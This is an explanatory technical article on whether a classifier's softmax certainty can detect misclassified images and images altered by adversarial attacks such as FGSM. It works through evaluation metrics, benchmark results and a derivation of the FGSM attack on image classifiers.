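# Output certainty as a detector of misclassified and adversarial images, including FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks

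## What a classifier's certainty is and how a detector built on it is scored

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It also gives a probability for every label on the list. The highest of these, the probability of the chosen label, is the classifier's certainty, which research papers also call confidence or maximum softmax probability (MSP). Classifiers make mistakes on ordinary images, and attackers can cause more by altering an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. A warning that an answer is probably wrong would help in both cases. The simplest method is to reject answers with low certainty, which requires no additional components.

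Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this rule as a baseline for later methods, and Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat it as the standard one. How well it works depends heavily on the type of error. A misclassified image is an unaltered image that the network labels wrongly, while an adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately changed slightly to get a wrong label. Certainty can also vary with the attack, so images altered by the Fast Gradient Sign Method can have quite different certainties from Carlini-Wagner images made with the smallest possible change.

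### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier turns the features that earlier layers have computed into one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

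Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label is cat and the certainty is 0.844. The logit margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, is 2. The probability margin, the same difference between probabilities, is 0.730.

The logit margin alone determines the ratio between the two largest probabilities, which in the example is e², or about 7.4. When the margin is zero, the two leading classes tie and the image lies on the decision boundary between them. Certainty there is at most 0.5, because the two equal probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. With ten classes, it can be as low as 0.1 if all ten tie.

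Some papers use a measure computed from all the class probabilities. Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the classes, is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 3 or 1.099 for three classes, when they share it equally. The cat example has an entropy of 0.524. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution measures how far the probabilities are from an equal split. It equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, or about 0.57 for the cat example, so sorting images by this divergence reverses the order given by entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this divergence in place of certainty and got highly correlated results.

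Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities or anything computed from them. If the logits had been 13, 11 and 10 instead of 3, 1 and 0, each exponential and their sum would have been e¹⁰ times larger, and that factor would cancel in the division. Softmax therefore keeps only the differences between the logits and discards their overall level.

Multiplying the logits by a positive number changes the certainty but not the label. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 raises the certainty to 0.980, and halving them lowers it to 0.629, but the label is still cat. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that a larger multiplier always lowers the entropy and raises the certainty. They also prove that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number is the only linear operation on them that preserves the label for every input, apart from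 adding the same amount to each, which softmax cancels. A certainty of 0.98 may therefore reflect only the scale of a particular network's logits.

Certainty also discards most of what the network has computed. Shin and Kim derive this for ViT-B/16, an image network whose last layer takes 768 features as input. To a first approximation, small changes to the features around any given input affect the certainty along only one direction and leave it unchanged along the other 767.

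### Thresholds, rates and areas

A detector built on certainty accepts every answer whose certainty reaches a chosen threshold and flags the rest, for instance by passing them to a person. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea of a classifier that may abstain to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. In practice, engineers set the threshold on held-out images, which introduces some noise. By Rabanser and Papernot's formula, an engineer who uses 1,000 images to set a threshold meant to accept 95% of answers should expect to miss that target by about 0.7 percentage points.

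In this example, a classifier labels ten images, eight of them correctly. The table lists the images in order of the classifier's certainty, lowest first. Each row gives the result of flagging that image and all the images above it.

| Certainty | Answer | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | right | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.56 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
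| 0.64 | wrong | 1 | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| 0.71 | right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.83 | right | 1 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.94 | right | 1 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
| 0.97 | right | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | right | 1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | right | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

A "positive" is an image that the detector should flag, in this case one that the classifier got wrong. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. With a threshold of 0.70, the detector flags both wrong answers and one right answer, so its true positive rate is 1, its false positive rate is 0.125, and its precision is two thirds.

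Those figures hold for only one threshold. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector in one number. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower certainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as one half. The ten images form 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. The wrong answer has the lower certainty in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher certainty than right ones.

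The precision-recall area (AUPR) does the same for precision and recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each row where the detector catches a new error. In the table, this gives (0.50 + 0.67) / 2, or 0.58. Chance level for this measure is the share of positives in the data, here 0.2, rather than 0.5.

Precision also depends on how rare errors are. If each right answer in the table is replaced by ten with the same certainty, there are 80 right answers and still two wrong ones. The true and false positive rates stay the same at every threshold, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But the threshold of 0.70 now flags twelve images, ten of them right answers, so precision drops from 0.67 to 0.17. The area under the precision-recall curve drops from 0.58 to 0.13. The detector ranks right and wrong answers as well as before, but there are now many more right answers that it can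 flag by mistake.

Real data show the same pattern. Much of this research uses two collections of small images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey and 28 pixels square. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. On MNIST, where their network got only 1.69% of the test images wrong, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 for certainty but a precision-recall area of just 0.48. That is far above the chance level of 0.017, but it still means many false alarms. When they counted right answers as the positives, the same detector's area rounded to 1.00, against a chance level of 0.98. A precision-recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class the researchers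 treated as positive, whereas AUROC is the same either way.

Researchers disagree about which summary to prefer. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots look too favourable when positives are rare, and many researchers have since made it a rule to use AUPR for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that rule. They prove that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPR more when the pair is near the top. They argue that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used, not on how rare the positives are. AUROC is useful for comparing one detector across several attacks because it does not depend on how many attacked images the experimenter included. Precision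 matters more to someone who has to review the flagged images by hand.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its certainty matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with a certainty of 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the networks of the time were mostly overconfident. They measured miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by certainty and averaging the gap between certainty and accuracy over the bins. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the gap was 4.6%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single well-chosen number, cut it to 0.83%.

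A threshold detector depends on whether right answers score above wrong ones, not on whether the scores are calibrated. Squaring every certainty in the table of ten images would turn 0.51 into 0.26 and 0.99 into 0.98, which would ruin any calibration. But the images would stay in the same order, and if the threshold were squared too, every rate in the table would stay the same. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection either. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its certainty is useless for detection because every right answer ties with every wrong one, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

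Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their MNIST network, and its mean certainty on these images was 91%. That figure makes no sense as a probability of being right, because the images contain no digits. But certainty was generally even higher on real digits, and it separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

Temperature scaling acts on the logits and not on the certainty itself, so with three or more classes it can change which of two images has the higher certainty. With two classes it cannot, because certainty then depends only on the logit margin. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one image with logits −2, −3 and −3 and another with 0, −0.1 and −3. The certainties are 0.576 and 0.512, so a detector would accept the first image before the second. Dividing all the logits by 3 changes the certainties to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. The first image still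 has the larger margin, so certainty and margin are not interchangeable as scores. Such swaps require rather finely tuned logits. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the quality of the ranking about the same. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved both.

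### Two tasks and two kinds of attacker

Researchers use the same score for two tasks, and a result on one is weak evidence about the other. In error detection, the detector separates wrong answers from right ones on unaltered images, while in attack detection it separates attacked images from unaltered ones. An unaltered photograph that the network mislabels is a positive in error detection, but in attack detection it is a negative unless the experimenters remove it beforehand.

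The two tasks also differ in where the positives come from. The classifier's accuracy determines how many ordinary mistakes there are, whereas in attack detection the experimenter creates the positives and decides how many to include and which attacks count as successful. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, kept an adversarial image only if the network gave its randomly chosen target class a probability above 50%, and their chance level of 50% for AUPR implies equal numbers of attacked and clean images. Hardly any deployed system would face such a mixture, so precision measured on it does not carry over to ordinary use. Such a success criterion also guarantees a minimum certainty for the attacked images. If an attack pushes their certainty above the level typical of clean images, the AUROC falls below 0.5, and a certainty threshold rejects clean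 images before attacked ones.

Results on attacked images also depend on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes an unaware attacker (its term is "zero-knowledge"), who attacks the classifier without knowing there is a detector, from a detector-aware attacker ("perfect-knowledge"), who knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool both. An unaware attacker can still be strong. In *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020), for example, the attacker has the classifier's complete architecture and weights and lacks only knowledge of the defence.

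An attacker who knows about a certainty detector can easily adapt an attack on the classifier to fool the detector too. Certainty is a function of the same logits the attacker already manipulates, and it is smooth except where two classes tie, so the attacker can add high certainty to the search objective. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors may look effective against fixed attacks on the classifier and then fail once an attack includes the detector's score in its objective. It recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the altered images stay within the permitted change, and reporting how often the attack succeeds, since a weak attack can make any detector look good.

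## Ordinary mistakes on unaltered images

The simplest test of certainty is error detection, which involves no attacker. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their baseline on this task in 2016. For MNIST, they trained a network with three fully connected layers of 256 units each. For the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a 40-layer residual network. They compared the certainties of right and wrong answers without modifying either network.

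| Test images | Share wrong | AUROC | Precision-recall area for errors (chance level) | Mean certainty of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 0.97 | 0.48 (0.017) | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 0.43 (0.05) | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 (0.21) | 66% |

The ranking gets worse as the classifier makes more mistakes, but it stays far above chance even on CIFAR-100, where one answer in five is wrong.

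### How a mistake can be certain and still rank low

The ideal score for detecting mistakes would be the true probability that the network's answer is right, given the image. Rabanser and Papernot argue that certainty ranks mistakes better the more closely it approximates that probability. Ordinary training pushes certainty toward it, because the usual training loss is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the classes. Even the ideal score would not reach an AUROC of 1 on ambiguous images, because some mistakes would get the same score as right answers to similar images.

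Many ordinary mistakes also occur between classes that look alike. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports that an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 made 708 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. It labeled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. An image that fits both classes about equally well lies close to the decision boundary, where certainty is low.

AUROC depends only on order, so certainty can separate right answers from wrong ones even though the wrong ones average 86% in the table. On MNIST, the right answer has the higher certainty in 97% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so most right answers must lie even closer to 1 than the wrong ones. Softmax squeezes large differences between logits into a narrow range of probabilities near 1. If only two classes are in contention, a certainty of 0.86 corresponds to a logit margin of 1.8, 0.99 to a margin of 4.6, and 0.9999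 to a margin of 9.2. The step from 0.99 to 0.9999 covers about as much logit margin as the step from 0.5 to 0.99.

The same reasoning applies to random noise. The MNIST network's mean certainty was higher on noise, at 91%, than on the digits it got wrong, and certainty separated noise from correctly classified digits less well than it separated the errors. Mean certainty on noise does not by itself determine how well the noise can be detected. Both CIFAR networks had a mean of 77%, but the AUROC was 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100, probably because the CIFAR-100 network is less certain of its right answers, so the noise stands out less.

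Rounding can damage the ranking because so many certainties lie just below 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most software uses, certainty becomes exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds all the others by about 17, so all images past that point tie. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that this happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 test images with a vision transformer, a type of network that is often extremely certain. Certainty's AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic, for the same network and images. They recommend computing softmax in 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature first. An experimenter who does neither may conclude that another score detects mistakes better than certainty when the difference is due only to rounding.

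### What a threshold costs

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images, getting 9,500 right and 500 wrong. This 5% error rate is about that of Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network. The next table shows the result of flagging every answer whose certainty is below each of three thresholds. The shares in brackets are invented, but they are realistic because joining the three ROC points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.9.

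| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 (40%) | 190 (2%) | 0.51 | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 400 (80%) | 950 (10%) | 0.30 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 470 (94%) | 2,850 (30%) | 0.14 | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the detector catches four in five mistakes, and the error rate among accepted answers falls from 5% to 1.2%. But seven in ten of the flagged images had been classified correctly. Raising the threshold to 0.99 catches 70 more mistakes but also flags another 1,900 correct answers.

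When mistakes are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC but a low precision-recall area for errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.93 and 0.43 respectively on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC of their three datasets but the highest precision-recall area, 0.62, because mistakes there are about four times as common as on CIFAR-10 and twelve times as common as on MNIST. Relative to chance, the area is highest on MNIST, at about 28 times the chance level, compared with about 9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on CIFAR-100.

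Gogulapati's counts from a real network look much like the invented ones. Rejecting the 1,000 least certain answers removed 425 of the 708 mistakes, or 60%, along with 575 right answers. A stricter threshold rejected 75% of the mistakes and 10.6% of the right answers, leaving 8,480 accepted answers, of which 175 were wrong. The most certain half of the test set contained only eight mistakes.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports that a residual network of the same depth on the same data had an accuracy of about 95% on all images and 99.5% on the most certain 80%. It therefore made about 40 mistakes among 8,000 accepted answers, compared with 98 for Gogulapati's less accurate network.

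An engineer who has to promise a maximum error rate needs labelled images to choose the threshold, and must allow for the chance that those images were unusually easy. Gogulapati set a limit of 5% and used 1,000 labelled images. The chosen threshold accepted 845 of them and got 15 of those wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on the true rate was higher, at 4.04%, because it had to cover 315 candidate rules at once with 95% confidence. On the test set, this threshold accepted 84.8% of the answers. With only 250 labelled images, the bound was looser, so the limit required a stricter threshold, which accepted 70.8%. The promise holds only for new images from the same source as the labelled ones.

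### Why few rival scores do better

Since 2016 researchers have proposed many replacements for certainty, but most rank ordinary mistakes no better. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared several that need only one pass through the network. They took four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained only a new last layer for each, separately on four datasets: CIFAR-10, the somewhat larger photographs of STL-10, natural and urban scenes, and retinal scans (OCTMNIST). They ran each of the 16 combinations three times on 1,000 test images.

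| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Scenes | Retinal scans | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Logit margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| Maximum logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| Energy | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. Like the maximum logit, it depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. If that level varies between images for reasons unrelated to correctness, the variation only adds noise to the ranking. Kalita and Singh attribute the weak result for energy to the new last layers, which were trained too briefly to calibrate the scale of the logits.

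The logit margin and entropy add little to certainty because they rank images in almost exactly the same order. In Gogulapati's experiment, the rank correlation between certainty and entropy rounded to 1.000, and the AUROC was 0.9230 for certainty and 0.9233 for entropy.

The scores can still disagree about individual images. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares an image with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to one with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first image has the higher certainty (0.60 against 0.55), but the second has the larger probability margin (0.32 against 0.21). Across four combinations of network and CIFAR dataset, certainty, entropy and the probability margin each performed best at least once. The differences were so small that confirming which score was best took between 68% and 91% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 images.

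A score could do better by using information that the logits do not contain. Kalita and Singh consider measurements of how the logits move when the image changes slightly. They prove that if, among images with identical logits, such a measurement is unrelated to whether the answer is right, then no score that combines it with the logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone. Their consistency score, which measures how well a prediction survives small changes to the image, performed worse than certainty on unaltered images in every group of networks they tested.

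Distances between features have a similar problem. A misclassified image should lie unusually far from the training images of its predicted class. In Gogulapati's experiment, distance to the centre of the predicted class alone reached an AUROC of 0.822. Adding it to certainty and entropy lowered their joint AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881, mostly because it moved mistakes up among the answers that certainty had ranked as safest.

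Shin and Kim's explanation is that training already pushes the features that distinguish the classes into the directions the last layer uses, so a distance measured in those features mostly repeats the information in the certainty score. In their tests, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all training images raised the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with certainty, this gain shrank to about 0.2 points.

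In Kalita and Singh's experiments, averaging predictions over several views of an image detected mistakes clearly better than plain certainty did. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish, certainty had an AUROC of 0.920 and the logit margin 0.921. They then ran each image through the network several times, flipped left to right or shifted by two pixels, and averaged the predictions. The certainty of this average reached 0.939. A network's probabilities depend partly on incidental details such as an object's exact position, and averaging cancels some of that effect, which gives a better estimate of the class probabilities. Counting only how often the views agree discards most of the information in those probabilities. Averaging did not help in a group of 13 ImageNet networks with new last layers, where it and plain certainty both scored 0.865. It also needs an extra pass through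 the network for every view.

### What other benchmarks found

The larger comparisons mostly agree with Kalita and Singh. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from four research fields that had rarely compared their results, on images ranging from wildlife-camera pictures to tissue slides. They scored each method by its error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. Certainty, or certainty averaged over repeated random passes through the network, was best or close to best on every ordinary test set. It also did well on corrupted images and on new varieties of known classes. Specialised methods did better only on images whose true class was missing from the training data. Bernhardt et al., in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six datasets and found that no advanced method consistently beat the softmax baseline.

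Jaeger and colleagues also explain why a new method can look better than this in the paper that introduces it. Some methods retrain the classifier, which changes its mistakes as well as the certainty scores. If retraining adds mistakes that are easy to detect, AUROC rises while the system gets worse. ConfidNet trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true class, and its original paper reported a higher AUROC than repeated passes with random units switched off. Jaeger and colleagues found that the repeated passes also made the classifier more accurate. When they counted the errors that got through, the repeated passes did better than ConfidNet on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

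Shin and Kim argue that certainty can be improved on, although the gains they report are small. They compared 20 detectors on five ImageNet networks, using photographs with artificial corruptions, unusually difficult natural photographs, and drawings and other renditions of the same classes. On three of the networks, certainty had an average AUROC between 0.832 and 0.854, and maximum logit, energy and every distance score did worse. One widely used distance score had an AUROC of 0.42, below chance, on the transformer ViT-B/16, but reached 0.81 on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B.

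Their own method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance, in the remaining directions, to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It combines this distance with certainty, which gets 70% to 95% of the weight. The combination raised the average AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4, where certainty was weakest. By their main measure, it matched or beat certainty in 382 of 385 test conditions and was negligibly worse in the other three. The method cannot catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because any distance measure would place that image close to the class's training images.

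The choice of network can matter much more than such refinements. Galil and colleagues measured 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and found large differences in how well certainty ranked correct answers above mistakes. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than the transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold raises its accuracy on accepted images above 95%, because too many of its mistakes are among its most certain answers. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it accepts fewer than half the images. Of the training methods Galil's group compared, distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved the ranking most. Shin and Kim found that two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same structure and initial training, but different fine-tuning, had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 on unaltered ImageNet images.

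Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of their classifiers, while Kalita and Singh measured the same average AUROC of 0.876 with and without it. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 prevents certainties from rounding to 1, which may account for part of the improvement in Galil and colleagues' larger comparison.

### Noise, new hospitals and changed class frequencies

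All these rankings depend on the images roughly matching the training data. Kalita and Singh tested their 14 CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to the test images at five strengths. The AUROC of certainty for detecting mistakes fell from 0.920 on the original images to 0.835 across all the corrupted ones. Entropy did about as well, at 0.837.

Random noise did the most damage. On noisy images, mean certainty exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average, so a network that was right half the time would have been about 88% certain. Noise made some wrong answers highly certain while other answers stayed near the boundary, and the AUROC of the logit margin fell to 0.753. The ranking would have changed little if noise had raised all the logit differences in the same proportion. A threshold chosen on clean images therefore accepts far too many answers on noisy images and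 separates right from wrong less well.

Certainty was still useful for judging a whole set of corrupted images. In a separate test with corruptions they made themselves, Kalita and Singh estimated a network's accuracy without any labels for the new images. They chose a certainty threshold on clean, labelled images so that the share of answers above it equalled the network's accuracy on those images, then used the share of new answers above that threshold as the estimate. It was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 when they used the mean certainty instead.

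In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks make a separate yes-or-no decision for each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, so the measure of certainty is the distance between a finding's logit and the threshold for reporting it. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were wrong.

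This distance was the best single predictor of a wrong report in five of six combinations of network and site, but its AUROC in those five was only 0.646 to 0.685. For one network, keeping only the half of the reports with the largest distances lowered the share of wrong reports in Hanoi from 57% to 42%. The distance was better at detecting findings that the networks failed to report, with AUROCs of 0.697 to 0.842 for one network.

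Thresholds carried over to new hospitals much less well than rankings did. At Stanford, one network ranked X-rays by the likelihood of fluid in the lungs with an AUROC above 0.82. But nearly all the Stanford cases scored below the reporting threshold from the original hospital, so the network found fewer than 1% of them, compared with 42% of cases at the original hospital.

Calibration can likewise fail on images from a new source. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* tested three classifiers that look for eye damage from diabetes. After temperature scaling, the average gap between certainty and accuracy was between 0.014 and 0.022 on the original data. On images from elsewhere it was between 0.086 and 0.149, and the temperature chosen on the original data barely reduced the gap. Even the classifier with the smallest gap on the new images did not perform well, as it gave many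 of them a probability near 0.5 and was right on about half of those.

Certainty can also be unreliable when the images look the same but some classes have become more common. In Kalita and Singh's retinal scans, 47.2% of the training images were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. In the test set, all four classes were equally common. A classifier learns how common each class is in training as well as what it looks like. By Bayes' rule, the probability it gives a class is proportional to how well the image fits that class times how common the class was in training.

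If a scan fits "normal" and "drusen" equally well and the other two classes not at all, the classifier favours "normal" by 0.472 to 0.080, which gives a certainty of 0.855. In the test set, where both classes are equally common, that answer is right only half the time. Certainty is therefore too high when the classifier wrongly picks a common class and too low when it correctly picks a rare one. One frozen network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans. Across the four frozen networks, certainty had its lowest AUROC, 0.778, on this dataset, although the scans' low resolution and the difficulty of the task probably contributed too.

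If the new frequencies are known, one can correct each class's logit by adding the logarithm of the class's new frequency and subtracting the logarithm of its old one. In the example, this adds 1.14 to the drusen logit and subtracts 0.64 from the normal one, so the two classes tie. Averaged over all the networks that Kalita and Singh trained on these scans, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%.

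To check that class frequencies alone could cause such failures, they trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images. On the ordinary, balanced test set, the network's accuracy fell from 86% to 75%, and the share of birds and cats it recognised fell from 77% to 9%.

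## Images altered by the Fast Gradient Sign Method

Unlike many images that a model misclassifies without an attack, an attacked image need not be ambiguous between two classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step. The certainty of the resulting wrong answer depends on the size of the step and on how far the original image was from the decision boundary.

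### Deriving the attack

The attacker needs the network's weights and the image's correct label. Training lowers a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer looks for a change that raises it. Let x be the list of pixel values and η the change to them. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. For small changes,

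loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

The attacker may change no pixel by more than ε. Under that limit, each product ηᵢgᵢ is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every pixel gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. One backward pass through the network, the calculation that training already uses, supplies all of g. Attack software usually then clips any pixel value that has left the valid range of 0 to 1.

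The sign function discards the size of each gᵢ. When a network is 99.9% certain of the right answer, its gradient is tiny because the loss is almost flat, but FGSM still takes a full-sized step. It does not locate the decision boundary first.

### Why tiny changes add up

In a linear classifier with two classes, the logit margin in favour of the correct class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. FGSM subtracts ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to each pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the margin, and the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight stays the same, doubling the number of pixels doubles the drop, even though each pixel still changes by at most ε.

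An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With a mean absolute weight of 0.02, the margin falls by 784 × 0.02 × ε, or 15.68ε. An image that starts with a margin of 1 reaches the decision boundary at ε = 1/15.68 ≈ 0.064, or about 6% of the range from black to white.

| ε | Margin for the correct class | Label | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | right | 0.73 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 | right | 0.63 |
| 0.064 | 0.00 | tie | 0.50 |
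| 0.10 | −0.57 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 0.15 | −1.35 | wrong | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | −2.92 | wrong | 0.95 |

Moving each pixel up or down by ε at random changes the margin far less than FGSM does, because most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the margin typically changes by 0.56ε, which is 1/28 of the change under FGSM. At ε = 0.25, the typical change is 0.14 for random moves, compared with 3.92 for FGSM.

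In an ordinary image, pixels that favour one class largely offset pixels that favour the other, so the margin is small compared with the change in output that an attack can cause. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) gives a precise version of this for a linear function whose weights point in a random direction. When the input has many dimensions, the change needed to flip the sign of the output is, with high probability, very small compared with the input.

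For a two-class linear model, no change within the same limit lowers the margin more than FGSM does. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s in MNIST, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. With ten classes, a single step usually can't be the best one against every wrong class, because each class has its own weights.

### Where the step ends

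The image in the table is misclassified once ε exceeds 0.064, but a certainty threshold of 0.70 flags the error only up to ε = 0.118. At ε = 0.128, twice the distance to the boundary, the certainty of the wrong label equals that of the right label before the attack, and any larger step raises it further. If a step moves nearly all the images in a test set more than twice the distance to their boundaries, the AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones falls below 0.5.

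Real images start at different distances from the boundary, and FGSM moves them all by the same ε. The next table shows five images in the same linear model with ε = 0.25, which reduces each image's margin by 3.92.

| Starting margin | Certainty before | Margin after | Label after | Certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | −2.92 | wrong | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.953 | −0.92 | wrong | 0.715 |
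| 4 | 0.982 | 0.08 | right | 0.520 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 2.08 | right | 0.889 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 4.08 | right | 0.983 |

A threshold of 0.90 flags the three images in the middle. The first image had the lowest certainty before the attack, but the network now labels it wrongly with a certainty of 0.949, so the threshold accepts it. The network still labels two of the three flagged images correctly. These two are false alarms in error detection, but they count as hits in attack detection if the test includes failed attacks.

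A certainty threshold catches FGSM images only when they lie near the decision boundary. Some later methods instead use the raw logits, repeat the prediction with dropout, or monitor whole batches of images.

### The 2014 measurements and a recent rerun

Goodfellow and colleagues reported both how often FGSM succeeded and how certain the networks were of their wrong answers.

| Network | Images | ε | Share wrong | Mean certainty of wrong answers |
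|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout, also trained on FGSM images | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow radial-basis | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

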